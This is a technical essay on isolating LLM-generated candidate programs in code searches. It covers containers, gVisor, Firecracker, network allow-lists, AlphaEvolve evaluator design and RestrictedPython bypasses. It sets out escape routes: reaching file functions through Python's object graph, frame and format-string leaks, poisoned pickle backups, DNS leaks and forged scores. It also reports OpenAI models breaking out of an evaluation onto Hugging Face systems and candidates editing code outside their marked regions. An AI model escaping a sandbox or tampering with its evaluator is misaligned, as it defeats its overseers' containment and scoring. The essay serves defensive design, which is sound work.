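The candidate still makes system calls to the host's kernel, and a bug in any permitted call could defeat the isolation. The gVisor project describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor is a competing product, but the point is sound. The project also notes that filters work best when tailored to one program, and that a filter loose enough for most programs has to expose most of the kernel. A code search can't tailor its filter this way, because the filter has to suit programs that haven't been written yet.

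The designer can still make the filter stricter than a general-purpose one. Python makes many of its system calls while it starts and loads libraries. If the evaluator starts Python and loads the libraries first, then applies the filter just before running the candidate, the list of permitted calls can be much shorter than the 312 in *Klear-CodeTest*. However, the candidate then can't load a library that the designer did not foresee.

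Seccomp also checks system calls one at a time, so it can't detect an unsafe combination such as reading a private file and then sending it. Kernel bugs can involve combinations too. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, an old Linux bug that let a program take control of system memory by combining ordinary file or debugging operations with several threads running at once.

### gVisor: a kernel in front of the kernel

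gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the candidate and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is a program written in Go that reimplements a large part of Linux. When the candidate makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it, and the Sentry does the work with its own code and records. It never passes the candidate's call through to the host.

If the candidate requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own table without contacting the host. Some requests do need the host. To open a file outside the sandbox, the Sentry can request a handle from the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more access. The Sentry runs inside namespaces and behind a seccomp filter that allows a short list of host calls. In the stricter configurations, it can't open host files or create network connections on its own.

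To escape through system calls, a candidate would therefore have to exploit a bug in the Sentry and then one in the host kernel, using only the system calls still available to the Sentry. According to the gVisor project, the two kernels share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

Some single faults could still defeat the isolation. The candidate's instructions run directly on the host's processor, so a hardware flaw can leak data between programs without any system call. A bug in how the processor or host kernel handles traps, the events that interrupt a running program, could also let the candidate bypass the Sentry. A fault in the software that starts containers could launch one without gVisor.

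gVisor also relies on the host for the limits that Chen and colleagues' firewall and control groups provide. Its *Security Model* assigns protection against exhausted memory and processor time to cgroups, and recommends network rules at the level of the container. A correctly working gVisor sandbox can still send out a secret if its owner has given it both the secret and a connection.

How much gVisor slows a candidate depends on what the candidate does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, pure computation runs at full speed, while system calls and some file operations take longer. That suits a search whose candidates mostly calculate. The guide's tests mainly used an interception method that it describes as the slowest, so they overstate the slowdown with the current default. Programs also can't use kernel features that the Sentry does not implement.

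### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the candidate its own complete operating-system kernel, the guest kernel, to which it makes ordinary system calls. The processor enforces the boundary around the virtual machine and transfers control to the host only on certain events. On the host, a hypervisor handles those events, and a process called the virtual machine monitor emulates devices such as a disk and a network card.

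If the candidate exploits a bug in the guest kernel, it gains control of only the virtual machine. The virtual machine still shares the processor and the hypervisor with the host, so a serious hypervisor bug would be enough for the candidate to escape. A bug in the monitor may also be enough, unless the monitor process is confined.

Firecracker, which Amazon developed to run customers' short programs, keeps the monitor small to reduce the chance of such bugs. Soon after its release it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than a million in QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. A wrapper called the jailer also restricts the monitor before the guest starts, so a candidate that took over the monitor would still be inside a sandbox.

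Whether this is safer than gVisor depends on the details. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the code imitating a device can be more complex than a system call, and that many virtual machine monitors run without a sandbox. Firecracker's design addresses much of that criticism, but a bug in the part of the hypervisor that runs in the host kernel would bypass the jailer.

| Layer | What the candidate shares with the host | A single fault that could be enough |
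|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Kernel, files, network and the user's rights | None needed |
| Container | The whole kernel | A bug in any kernel function within reach |
| Container with seccomp and Landlock | The permitted part of the kernel | A bug in a permitted call or in the filtering code |
| gVisor | The processor, and the few host calls that the Sentry makes | A processor flaw or a bug in the host's handling of traps |
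| Small virtual machine | The processor and the hypervisor | A bug in the hypervisor |

### Start-up time

A search needs a clean environment for each candidate, so the time to create one matters. Amazon Web Services (2019) advertised that Firecracker could launch a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds, start 150 a second on one host, and use less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead for each. Its developers, Agache, Brooker and colleagues, reported launch times of about 100 milliseconds in *Firecracker* (2020), or 150 including the request to the management interface, and memory overhead of about 3 megabytes, compared with 131 for QEMU.

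Google announced a newer service in July 2026. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) describes the company's own demonstration, in which 1,000 sandboxes started, ran Python code and stopped, with an average latency of 500 milliseconds. This figure isn't comparable with Amazon's because it includes running the code. In gVisor's own start-up tests, most of the overhead came from Docker.

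These delays are small for an LLM-driven search. An average OpenEvolve run has 1,671 candidates, so starting a machine for each one in turn would add about four minutes at 150 milliseconds per start, or 14 minutes at 500 milliseconds. Dyachenko's genetic search involves about 1.6 million programs per puzzle. Starting their machines one by one would take 67 hours at 150 milliseconds each, and a host that launched 150 a second would still need three hours. A small interpreter or WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that runs inside another program, is more practical for searches of that size.

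If the evaluator reuses one virtual machine for many candidates, a candidate might leave behind a file or a background process that affects the next one's score. The host would be as safe as before, but the candidates would no longer be protected from one another. Tierra's parasites depended on this kind of shared environment. A compromise is to restore a saved copy of a freshly started machine before each candidate, if restoring is faster than starting a new one.

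### SandboxEval: checking the settings

The layers protect the host only if they are configured correctly. SandboxEval, by Rabin and colleagues, checks this from inside the sandbox with 51 small Python programs. The researchers first tried to generate these tests with three versions of Code Llama, an LLM for programming. On average, only 16 percent of the output was valid Python, or 40 percent after they removed the explanations around the code. Most of the valid programs still did not run properly, so the researchers wrote the tests themselves.

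Each test has one of three results: accessed, denied or unknown. An "accessed" result isn't always a problem, because a program may need to know the time zone, and almost any program needs to read its own interpreter's files. The researchers intended the list partly as a basis for discussing what a candidate needs and what the designer can take away.

Dyff, the platform that ran the tests, was designed much like the Codex sandbox. It ran untrusted code in containers on Kubernetes, under gVisor, as an ordinary user, and with time and resource limits. Its network rules blocked everything except a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needed. The program received any data as a read-only copy.

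Test programs inside the sandbox could read details of the operating system, processor, memory, disk and network interface. They could not list other users, see other users' processes or open the home directory of root, the administrator account. A search ten directories deep found 5,901 writable files, all in either the area for temporary files or the one Linux uses to expose information about running processes. The researchers concluded that none of these directories offered an easy route to the host.

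The most useful finding was that the environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts, contained keys. This led the team to review whether the container needed them. A key does little damage if the candidate can't use it or send it anywhere, so Dyff's network rules were the main protection against a leak. One mistake in those rules would have given a candidate both the keys and a way to use or leak them. Google's Cloud Run sandboxes also withhold the surrounding service's environment variables, so a candidate doesn't receive any keys stored there.

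Cloud Run gives each sandbox a read-only view of the surrounding container's files and, when the sandbox ends, discards anything it wrote. This protects the service well, but a candidate program may be able to read the expected answers if the developer has stored them in that container, so an evaluator needs its own check as well as the sandbox.

SandboxEval's tests attempt ordinary operations one at a time and don't look for bugs in the Sentry or the host kernel, so they don't measure how strong gVisor is. A good result on one Dyff installation shows that its restrictions are set up properly, which the evidence from the research laptop suggests is worth checking. It provides little evidence about whether the installation would contain a capable program that keeps probing.

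### The network as an allow-list

The Codex sandbox's firewall permitted only the connections used to control the experiment. Later systems often permit more, because programs need to install libraries, fetch data or call an LLM. For example, Docker's sandboxes for coding agents offer a default list of permitted destinations that covers LLM providers, package managers, code-hosting sites and common cloud services (Docker, *Policies*).

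Allowing a candidate program to contact a server also lets it use much of what that server can do. If the server stores files for the public, the candidate may be able to leave data where anyone can collect it. If the server contacts other servers on request, the candidate's messages may reach destinations that are not on the allow-list. The closure of a network allow-list therefore includes every place that data can reach through the approved servers, and the sandbox's owner usually controls only which servers the candidate contacts directly.

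Docker warns in its documentation that allowing a broad domain, such as a code-hosting site, permits access to everything on it, including user-posted content that an agent could use to carry data out. E2B's *internet access*, which documents a sandbox service for AI agents, notes that approving a name server permits all traffic to it, not just the name lookups the setting is meant for.

A name lookup, which translates a website's name into a numerical address, is itself communication with another computer. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents, had a sandbox mode that still answered name lookups when users expected no network access. According to The Hacker News, the security company BeyondTrust showed that this could undermine the isolation, and rated the problem 7.5 out of 10. How much data an attacker could have reached depended on the permissions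 the customer had given the interpreter.

Amazon replied that the behaviour was intended. It told customers who needed complete isolation to use a different mode, which runs the interpreter inside a private network where they set the rules. This remedy is workable, but the feature called "sandbox" still does not provide the isolation many users would infer from its name. Vercel, a cloud company with a competing service, offers a strict mode that also blocks name lookups, but its default mode leaves the internet open.

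Vercel had designed the other layers carefully. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, each Vercel sandbox is a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the firewall runs on the host, so code inside the virtual machine can't modify it. The company was confident enough to set aside $1 million for a two-week contest in which outsiders tried to defeat the virtual machine's isolation or the firewall.

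In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in the network filtering. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that an approved server could pass data to an unapproved one without the sandbox contacting the second server directly. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. It said Vercel needed time to work out a fix. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley.

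Neither the virtual machine nor the check on the first destination had failed. Vercel's documentation already acknowledged a related limit. A list of approved domains controls the domain name used to connect, but not which application finally handles the request. The documentation advises customers to approve narrow, single-purpose addresses. This reduces what each entry can reach, but customers still have to know how the server behind each address handles what it receives.

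According to OpenAI's technical report, in July 2026 OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to isolate a cybersecurity evaluation from the internet and compromised parts of the production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox can limit the damage from a network failure. In Docker's and Vercel's designs, software on the host can add a key to an approved request after it leaves the virtual machine, so the candidate can use a service without seeing the key. But the host software must attach each key only to the right requests. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, Docker released a fix in November 2026 for a flaw that could, without any escape from the virtual machine, send keys to destinations the developer had not approved.

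For most code searches, the simplest option is to block all network access. A candidate that sorts numbers or packs boxes doesn't need to install libraries during evaluation, since the designer can install them beforehand. The evaluator can supply the input and collect the answer through a channel that accepts only data of the expected form and size. A candidate could still leak information through that channel, but only to the evaluator.

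### What replaced the 2021 design

The parts of the Codex sandbox are still in use. Dyff combined gVisor with strict network rules in 2025, and the gVisor project continues to recommend its software for running coding agents at scale. The program inside the sandbox has changed most. In 2021 it was usually a short function, which the sandbox ran against a few tests. By 2026, OpenAI's research containers could give a model a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software, with network rules that varied by task.

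In August 2026, OpenAI set out a stricter design for this work. It requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, whereas the Codex sandbox had relied on gVisor. It also requires two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The design forbids high-risk workloads "direct or transitive Internet access", which includes access through other services, but it permits a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxed programs can still reach, and is adding monitoring and a faster way to stop evaluations.

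The design assumes that any single workload, service or machine may fail, which is a sounder assumption than the one behind a plain container. But OpenAI is describing work in progress, and the claims about how well the new layers will work come from OpenAI itself.

Two network layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose one installation in 100 has a hole in its sandbox rules and one in 100 has a hole in its cluster rules. If the mistakes are independent, only one installation in 10,000 has both. But if an engineer copies one list of approved destinations into both layers, and the list includes a server that forwards data elsewhere, neither layer will block traffic to that server.

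## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: Python candidates and the evaluators that run them

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used an LLM instead of random mutation to search for better Python programs. One of its tasks was the cap set problem. Each point has *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible without any three of them adding up to zero modulo 3.

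### One candidate's path through FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote most of the program themselves. This fixed skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The search changes only the function that assigns each point a numerical priority.

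FunSearch builds each prompt from two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short programs. It adds the first line of a third version, and the LLM writes the rest. An evaluator then runs the skeleton with the new function on predefined inputs, such as several values of *n*. If the program exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid result, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise, FunSearch combines the scores for the different inputs, for example by averaging them. The published results took about a million LLM samples, and a typical experiment ran 150 evaluators in parallel.

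The skeleton adds only points that keep the cap set valid, whatever priorities the function returns, so a poor function produces a small set rather than an invalid one. But this protection covers only the function's return values. The function's body is ordinary Python, so it can open a file or start another program while computing a priority. It is also part of the same program as the scoring code, which it could replace at runtime.

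### The missing sandbox

DeepMind's published code does not include a sandbox. Its introductory file, which jonppe's *FunSearch* reproduces alongside a later working version, lists the sandbox for untrusted code among the missing parts and suggests that users adapt the code to a sandbox of their own. Anyone who connected the code to an LLM therefore had to find a way to contain the generated programs before running it.

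jonppe's version offers two arrangements. The first puts the whole search in a container and runs each candidate there as a separate process. jonppe calls this process "not fully safe" and says that it mainly makes invalid code less likely to break the search. Invalid code was certainly common with weak models. One small model mostly wrote functions that failed with an indexing error.

The container protects most of the host, but it also holds the key for the LLM service and needs a network connection to use it. A candidate that can reach both could send the key to an outsider. The container shares a folder with the host, where the search saves and loads backups as part of its normal operation. These backups use Python's pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. A candidate that can write to the folder could escape the container by replacing a backup with a file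 that attacks the host when somebody loads it there.

In the second arrangement, the main program starts separate containers for the candidates and runs outside them, so the candidates can be denied access to the key and the database.

### From one function to marked regions

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) extended the method from single functions to whole files. FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of Python, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any language, and its evaluations can run for hours on many accelerators at once. It needs thousands of LLM samples instead of millions, so there are fewer programs to contain, but each is longer and may come from a more capable model. The sandbox may also have to expose more of the host, because a candidate that uses a graphics processor (GPU) needs access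 to the GPU's driver.

The user puts the comments EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END around each part of the code that the search may change, and everything outside them serves as the skeleton. The LLM usually replies with pairs of passages, each containing text to find in the current program and its replacement. The user can therefore keep data loading, function names and scoring code fixed, and anyone can check this by comparing the text before and after.

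The markers have no effect when the program runs, because Python ignores comments. Code inside a marked region can still call or replace anything else the program has loaded, including the scoring function, which is in the same file in the paper's example. The usual advice to keep imports outside the region doesn't prevent this. If the skeleton imports Python's operating-system module to build file names, the evolved code can use it to delete files without importing anything itself. Some candidates have also changed the text outside their region, as a later section describes.

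The find-and-replace format doesn't keep changes small enough to review easily. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) analysed an open-source search that uses the same format and found that, depending on the problem, between 86 and 94 percent of the edits covered more than 80 percent of the parent program.

### Google writes the programs and the customer runs them

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Software on the customer's side requests candidates from Google, runs them through the evaluator and returns the scores. The evaluator can run anywhere. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, ran its candidates directly on the GPUs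 of its Frontier supercomputer.

InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* presents this division as useful for companies with code they cannot share. It lets them keep their test data and evaluator private, although Google stores the source code of every candidate. The customer must also build the sandbox, because the customer's machines are at risk.

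According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, Google sends each candidate with a lock token, a string that reserves the candidate for one worker, and the customer's software has to return the token with the score. The token doesn't show that the score is correct, and Google can't check the score without running the program itself.

The customer's software also needs Google Cloud credentials that let it edit the experiment. A candidate that runs as an ordinary process under the same account may have access to them. If it could also find the lock token and reach the network, it could submit an arbitrary score before the evaluator finished. The service would then reject the evaluator's real score, because it accepts only one evaluation of each candidate. Running the candidate without credentials or a network connection prevents this.

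### Three gates

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluator's work into three gates: validation, verification and evaluation.

Validation checks the candidate for syntax errors and forbidden constructs without running its main logic. A program that fails skips the other gates and receives a large flat penalty. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* adds security reviews and checks on the outside services the code uses. This gate removes malformed programs and recognisable threats with little computation, but by Rice's theorem it can't identify every harmful program.

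Checking whether a program loads or compiles also requires care. When an evaluator imports a Python file, Python runs all the code outside the file's functions. A C++ program can include another file, such as the file of expected answers, and the compiler may print lines of that file in its error message. Google Cloud recommends returning failure details to AlphaEvolve for use in later prompts, so the LLM could receive the answers even though the candidate never ran. To prevent this, the customer has to keep secret files away from both the compiler and the candidate, and filter error messages before returning them.

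Verification runs the candidate in an isolated environment and tests whether it gives correct results. The isolation protects the host at this stage, and its strength depends on what the customer builds. The tests catch wrong answers only on the inputs they cover.

Evaluation measures how well a correct program performs, for example its speed or memory use. Google describes an isolated environment only for verification, but the performance tests need one too. These tests may use larger inputs and run for longer, so a program that wastes time before doing harm, like Franco and Gershenson's slow copy, could pass the shorter verification tests and reach its harmful part during evaluation.

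For demanding evaluations, Google offers a ready-made system that runs each evaluation as a separate, short-lived job in a container on virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases*. Customers with smaller workloads can evaluate candidates locally or on Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers. According to Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run*, Cloud Run's sandboxes withhold the surrounding service's keys and, by default, block the metadata server, which gives programs on Google's machines their credentials.

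### Time limits and penalties

Google Cloud tells customers to stop a candidate after 30 minutes at most, which frees the worker for another candidate, and to submit a severe penalty, such as −100,000. It tells them to end the candidate's thread, but Python has no supported way to kill a thread from outside. A Python evaluator should therefore run each candidate in a separate process, which it can kill along with any processes the candidate has started.

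The cutoff mainly keeps slow candidates from using up the search's capacity. The service allows up to 30 candidates at a time and seven days per experiment, so if every candidate used its full half hour, an experiment could evaluate only 10,080 of the 100,000 candidates it is allowed. Good candidates may also run close to the limit. On three problems, Assumpção and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.56 between a program's score and its evaluation time, so selection may favour slower programs. No practical time limit can stop a candidate from deleting files, because deletion can take milliseconds.

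FunSearch discards a failed program, whereas AlphaEvolve's customers give it a very low score. AlphaEvolve always maximises the score, so a customer who wants short running times has to submit them as negative numbers. If the evaluator measures time in microseconds, a correct program that takes a quarter of a second scores −250,000, and a failed program given −100,000 would rank above it. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve ignores programs with large negative scores, but the score alone can't distinguish a failed program from a slow one. The penalty for failure should be lower than any score a working program could receive. Google elsewhere suggests −1,000,000,000,000, which is much safer.

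Google Cloud recommends graded penalties for the verification gate, even for strict requirements. A program that passes four out of five tests then scores better than one that passes none, which guides the search toward correct programs. Graded penalties make sense for correctness but not for containment, because a program that read one forbidden file could offset the penalty by performing well elsewhere and become a parent. Any forbidden operation should receive the full penalty, whichever gate detects it.

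### Four forbidden names

Google Cloud also advises customers to run a syntax-tree filter on every candidate and reject code that contains constructs such as eval, exec, getattr or setattr. Python's eval and exec run text as code. getattr and setattr read or change an object's attribute by name, and the program can build that name while it runs. For example, a program could join "re" and "move" and use getattr to fetch the function that deletes files, without the word "remove" appearing in its source.

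Rejecting these four names makes a program's other actions easier to see, but it doesn't block those actions. A candidate can import the operating-system module and delete a file without using any of the four. Google presents the names as examples, so a customer would at least need to add rules for imports and file access. Filters that rely on lists of names also have a poor record, for reasons the next section explains.

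The filter can also reject harmless programs, because getattr is common in ordinary Python. If the customer's own skeleton uses it, the filter must check only the marked regions, or it will reject every candidate. Customers who evolve C++, Java or Verilog (a language for designing circuits) need a different parser and a different list.

### What the open-source searches do by default

Four open-source searches run candidates in considerably different ways, according to OpenEvolve's documentation, ShinkaEvolve's *Automated Scientific Evolution*, the CodeEvolve paper by Assumpção and colleagues, and HELIX's *Security Policy*.

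| Search | How candidates run by default | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | However the user's evaluator runs them | A Docker container around the whole search |
| ShinkaEvolve | As local jobs, in the example configuration | A Docker container for jobs on a cluster |
| CodeEvolve | In a sandbox with time and memory limits | The sandbox is already the default |
| HELIX | Through the user's evaluator, with no time limit | A container or virtual machine around HELIX, which the user sets up |

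OpenEvolve passes the evaluator the path to the candidate's file and recommends an ordinary Python installation. Unless the evaluator adds isolation, the candidate runs with all the user's permissions. The Docker option limits the damage, but its example command gives the container write access to the directory where the user starts the search, which in the example contains the evaluator. A candidate could rewrite the evaluator, and the change would remain on the host after the container is gone.

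Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve can also run candidates on a cluster in a Conda environment. Conda gives a job its own software libraries but doesn't restrict the job's access to files or the network, so it isn't a substitute for the Docker option. The example settings for cluster jobs include a one-hour time limit and 8 gigabytes of memory.

CodeEvolve has the strictest default of the four. Its limits deal with candidates that fail to run, which made up between 12 and 68 percent of the total, depending on the task and how the search generated them. Users still need to check whether the sandbox also restricts file and network access.

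HELIX needs containment before the evaluator starts, because it has the coding agent Claude Code edit the candidate's files directly, with permission checks switched off. FunSearch's LLM only returns text. HELIX gives each candidate a git worktree, a separate working copy of the project, which helps protect the user's original from accidental edits. But a worktree is only a directory, so it doesn't stop a process from opening files elsewhere on the disk.

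HELIX's policy is unusually clear about what it does not cover. It excludes malicious configuration files and malicious evaluators, leaves time limits to the user, and advises running HELIX only where a compromised Claude Code session would be acceptable. For production use, it suggests a container or virtual machine, which would protect the host better. But if a single container holds the whole search, the candidates still share it with the evaluator and any keys inside.

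### Releasing the winner

The search's sandbox no longer protects anyone once a user takes the best program out of it. Sometimes the user needs only the program's output. FunSearch's best cap set in eight dimensions has 512 points, and for any two of them, only one other point would complete a forbidden triple. A separate checker can verify the set by confirming that this point is absent for each of the 130,816 pairs, without running the evolved function again.

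A scheduling rule has to keep running. Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, uses a rule that an early version of AlphaEvolve discovered. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine this priority:

priority = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

If a job needs half the processor capacity and half the memory, the priority is −3. If it needs half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the priority is −5.8. Borg therefore tends to avoid machines where the job would use up one resource and leave much of the other unused.

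The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job, so Novikov and colleagues describe its decisions as effectively correct by construction. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory for it. As in the cap set program, fixed code limits the effect of the function's output.

Google developed the rule in a simulator that used past records of its data centres, then tested it on more recent data that the search had not seen. The rule beat the existing one, so Google introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

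The paper does not mention a human review of this rule's code, though engineers may well have done one. Google preferred AlphaEvolve to a neural network partly because people can read and debug its output, and the printed function is only a few lines of arithmetic. A reader can quickly see, for example, that it would divide by zero for a job that needs no processor capacity. Test data might not include such a job, and Borg may already exclude it.

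Novikov and colleagues describe more checking for two other results. Chip designers validated an evolved change to a circuit, and the modified circuit also had to pass formal checks of its function. For low-level, compiler-generated code, AlphaEvolve compared each change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The extra scrutiny is reasonable because these changes could have produced wrong results, whereas the scheduling rule could only choose among acceptable machines.

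Google's customers have to make this decision themselves. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe the last step as deploying the optimised algorithm directly into production, but they also quote a director at the software company JetBrains who says that engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the release. InfoQ warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. Few customers will have a rule as short as Borg's to inspect. If the winning program is several hundred lines long, they can still run it in production under a restricted account with time and memory limits, so that a mistake in the review does less harm.

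## RestrictedPython and later filters: a safe subset of Python

A syntax-tree filter checks a program's parsed structure before the program runs. Google Cloud's advice to reject programs that use names such as eval and getattr describes a small filter of this kind. Other filters go further and try to restrict Python to a safe subset, so that an evaluator can run candidates in its own process without a container or virtual machine. RestrictedPython, a library from the developers of the Zope web application server, is one of the oldest still in use. Zope let people write short scripts through a browser, so it had to run Python that the server's owners had not read.

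### Filtering a five-line program

This candidate ranks machines for a computing job and prefers the one that would have the least memory left over:

```python
def priority(job, machine):
    spare = machine.memory - job.memory
    if spare < 0:
        return -1000
    return -spare
```

The filter first uses Python's own parser to turn the text into a tree. The function definition is at the top, with an assignment, an if statement and a return statement below it. The assignment contains a subtraction, and each side reads an attribute called memory. The parser drops comments and turns quoted text into a single constant, so the filter won't reject a program just because a comment mentions deleting files.

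The filter then visits every node of the tree and compares it with a list of rules. It might refuse all imports, all while loops, and the names eval and open. This candidate contains none of them. If it imported Python's operating-system module, the filter would find an import node and reject the program before any of it ran.

The tree can't settle everything, because it doesn't show what kind of object "machine" will be. RestrictedPython therefore rewrites each attribute read as a call to a guard function. The second line becomes:

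```python
    spare = _getattr_(machine, "memory") - _getattr_(job, "memory")
```

When the program runs, the guard receives the object and the attribute's name, and either returns the value or raises an error. RestrictedPython rejects source code that uses names beginning with an underscore, so a candidate can't call or replace the guard. Similar guards cover loops, list items and changes to objects.

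Finally, the evaluator runs the rewritten program with only a short list of built-in functions considered harmless, such as `len` and `max`. Python normally gives every program more than a hundred built-in names, including `open`.

### Every value leads to the interpreter

Leaving `open` off the list hides the name from the candidate, but the function is still in memory because the rest of the process uses it. The candidate may be able to reach it another way.

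Every value in Python has a link to its type. Types have links to the more general types they are built on, and these all lead to one common ancestor, which can list the types derived from it. Many of those types come from libraries and have their own functions. A function written in Python has a link to the global variables of its module, which often include other modules. A program that starts from the number 3 and follows enough links may therefore reach a function that opens files or starts other programs, even if that function's name appears nowhere in the program's text.

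The objects in memory and the links between them form a graph. The candidate starts with its inputs, its constants and the permitted built-in functions, and the filter is safe only if no path leads from any of these to a dangerous function. Each step along an unsafe path can be an attribute read that is harmless on its own. Banning certain attribute names removes the links with those names, but an attacker can still use any path that remains.

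Most of the revealing attributes have names that begin and end with two underscores, and filters commonly refuse all such names, but some have ordinary names. A permitted library function may also read a revealing attribute for the candidate, and the guard doesn't check that read because the filter rewrote only the candidate's code. A bug in the interpreter can also let a program access memory without reading any attributes.

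### The end of restricted mode and pysandbox

Python once had its own restricted mode, a standard module called rexec that ran code with fewer built-in functions and modules. In 2001, Python 2.2 changed how classes work and let programs subclass built-in types, which gave restricted code new ways to escape. The developers disabled rexec in Python 2.3, explaining that nobody had the time or interest to fix it, and later removed it from Python 3.

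Victor Stinner, a developer of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, tried again with pysandbox. It used an allow-list for built-in functions and a deny-list for object attributes (Stinner, 2011, *Python jails*). In *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) acknowledged that the design relied mostly on deny-lists, so anything he had forgotten to list would be a vulnerability. At that stage he considered pysandbox a proof of concept that worked fairly well for short scripts.

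In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) concluded after three years of work that pysandbox was "broken by design", as other developers had already told him. He had hoped to add it to CPython once it was safe and stable. As a first step, he had proposed a dictionary type that programs can't change, but Python's developers rejected it.

Stinner also had a practical reason for giving up. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Nelson, 2013) quotes his explanation that the protections blocked ordinary operations such as deleting an entry from a dictionary. The sandbox also couldn't safely pass arbitrary objects to the program inside, and users couldn't switch off an inconvenient protection because security depended on having all of them. Stinner thought the result was unusable for anything much more complex than a line of arithmetic. The limit on passing objects would matter less in a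 code search, where an evaluator can often supply plain numbers and lists. But blocking operations such as dictionary deletion would still prevent candidates from using a good deal of ordinary Python.

On the *pysandbox* project page, Stinner tells users to run Python inside a sandbox instead of putting a sandbox inside Python. Nick Coghlan (2013), another CPython developer, took a similar view in *The pysandbox project is broken*. He trusted only operating-system mechanisms such as SELinux, which restricts what Linux processes can access, and those only to some extent. He noted that even Lua, a much smaller language, was hard to secure inside a shared process.

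PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, had a sandbox that put the boundary between processes. The interpreter had to send all requests for system access to a host application in a separate process, according to Coghlan (2014) in *Reviving restricted mode?*. The host needed a policy for answering them, and Stinner had heard that this policy was very hard to write. D'Aprano (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, asked whether somebody should write an independent Python compiler designed for sandboxing from the start, an idea close to the later interpreter Monty.

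In 2016, the programmer Jon Ribbens invited Python's developers to break a new syntax-tree filter. Stinner (2016, *Challenge*) found that a permitted library function could read a protected attribute with Python's real attribute reader, bypassing the guarded replacement. He also found that blocking attributes by name wasn't enough, because a program could reach the same attributes through another part of an object. Ribbens accepted that sandboxing Python would require a CPython without bugs that let programs execute arbitrary code (exchange quoted in Turner 2016, *Challenge*). CPython's source files included a collection of programs known to crash it.

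### RestrictedPython's advisories

RestrictedPython isn't a complete sandbox, according to its documentation. It lets an application define a restricted environment and decide which objects to put there. Security advisories from 2023 to 2025 describe ways to bypass its guards using permitted features.

The first, CVE-2023-37271, was published in July 2023 and concerned generators, functions that pause after each value they produce. For each running or paused function, Python keeps a record called a frame, which holds the function's local variables and, while it runs, a link to its caller's frame. RestrictedPython permitted generators but didn't block access to their frames, because its rule against names with leading underscores didn't cover the relevant attributes. A program could follow the links from its own frame to unrestricted code and potentially run anything. In a code search, that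 unrestricted code could be the evaluator, with the expected answers among its local variables. The maintainers fixed the flaw by blocking the attributes that expose frames and similar internal records.

In August 2023, the maintainers published CVE-2023-41039, a vulnerability involving string formatting. Python's format method fills in a template that can name attributes of the inserted values. The template appears in the syntax tree only as text, and the method reads the attributes at run time without calling the guard, so a program could read objects that the application meant to protect. The fix blocked the two formatting methods of strings and a formatting class in Python's string module, so candidates lost a convenient way to print tables of results.

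A third advisory, CVE-2024-47532, involved error handling. When a program looks up an attribute that doesn't exist, recent versions of Python attach the object to the error. A program that caught the error and had access to the string module could obtain protected information. RestrictedPython 7.3 fixed this. Applications that didn't need the string module could also have removed it, and leaving it out by default would have been sounder for a language meant to be small.

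CVE-2025-22153, from January 2025, was caused by a bug in CPython, so no guard on attributes could have prevented it. Python 3.11 had added a form of error handling for groups of exceptions, and RestrictedPython permitted it. When a program used this feature, the bug could make the interpreter treat one type of object as another, which let the program bypass RestrictedPython. RestrictedPython's maintainers thought the bug should be fixed in CPython, and meanwhile removed the feature from RestrictedPython in version 8.0.

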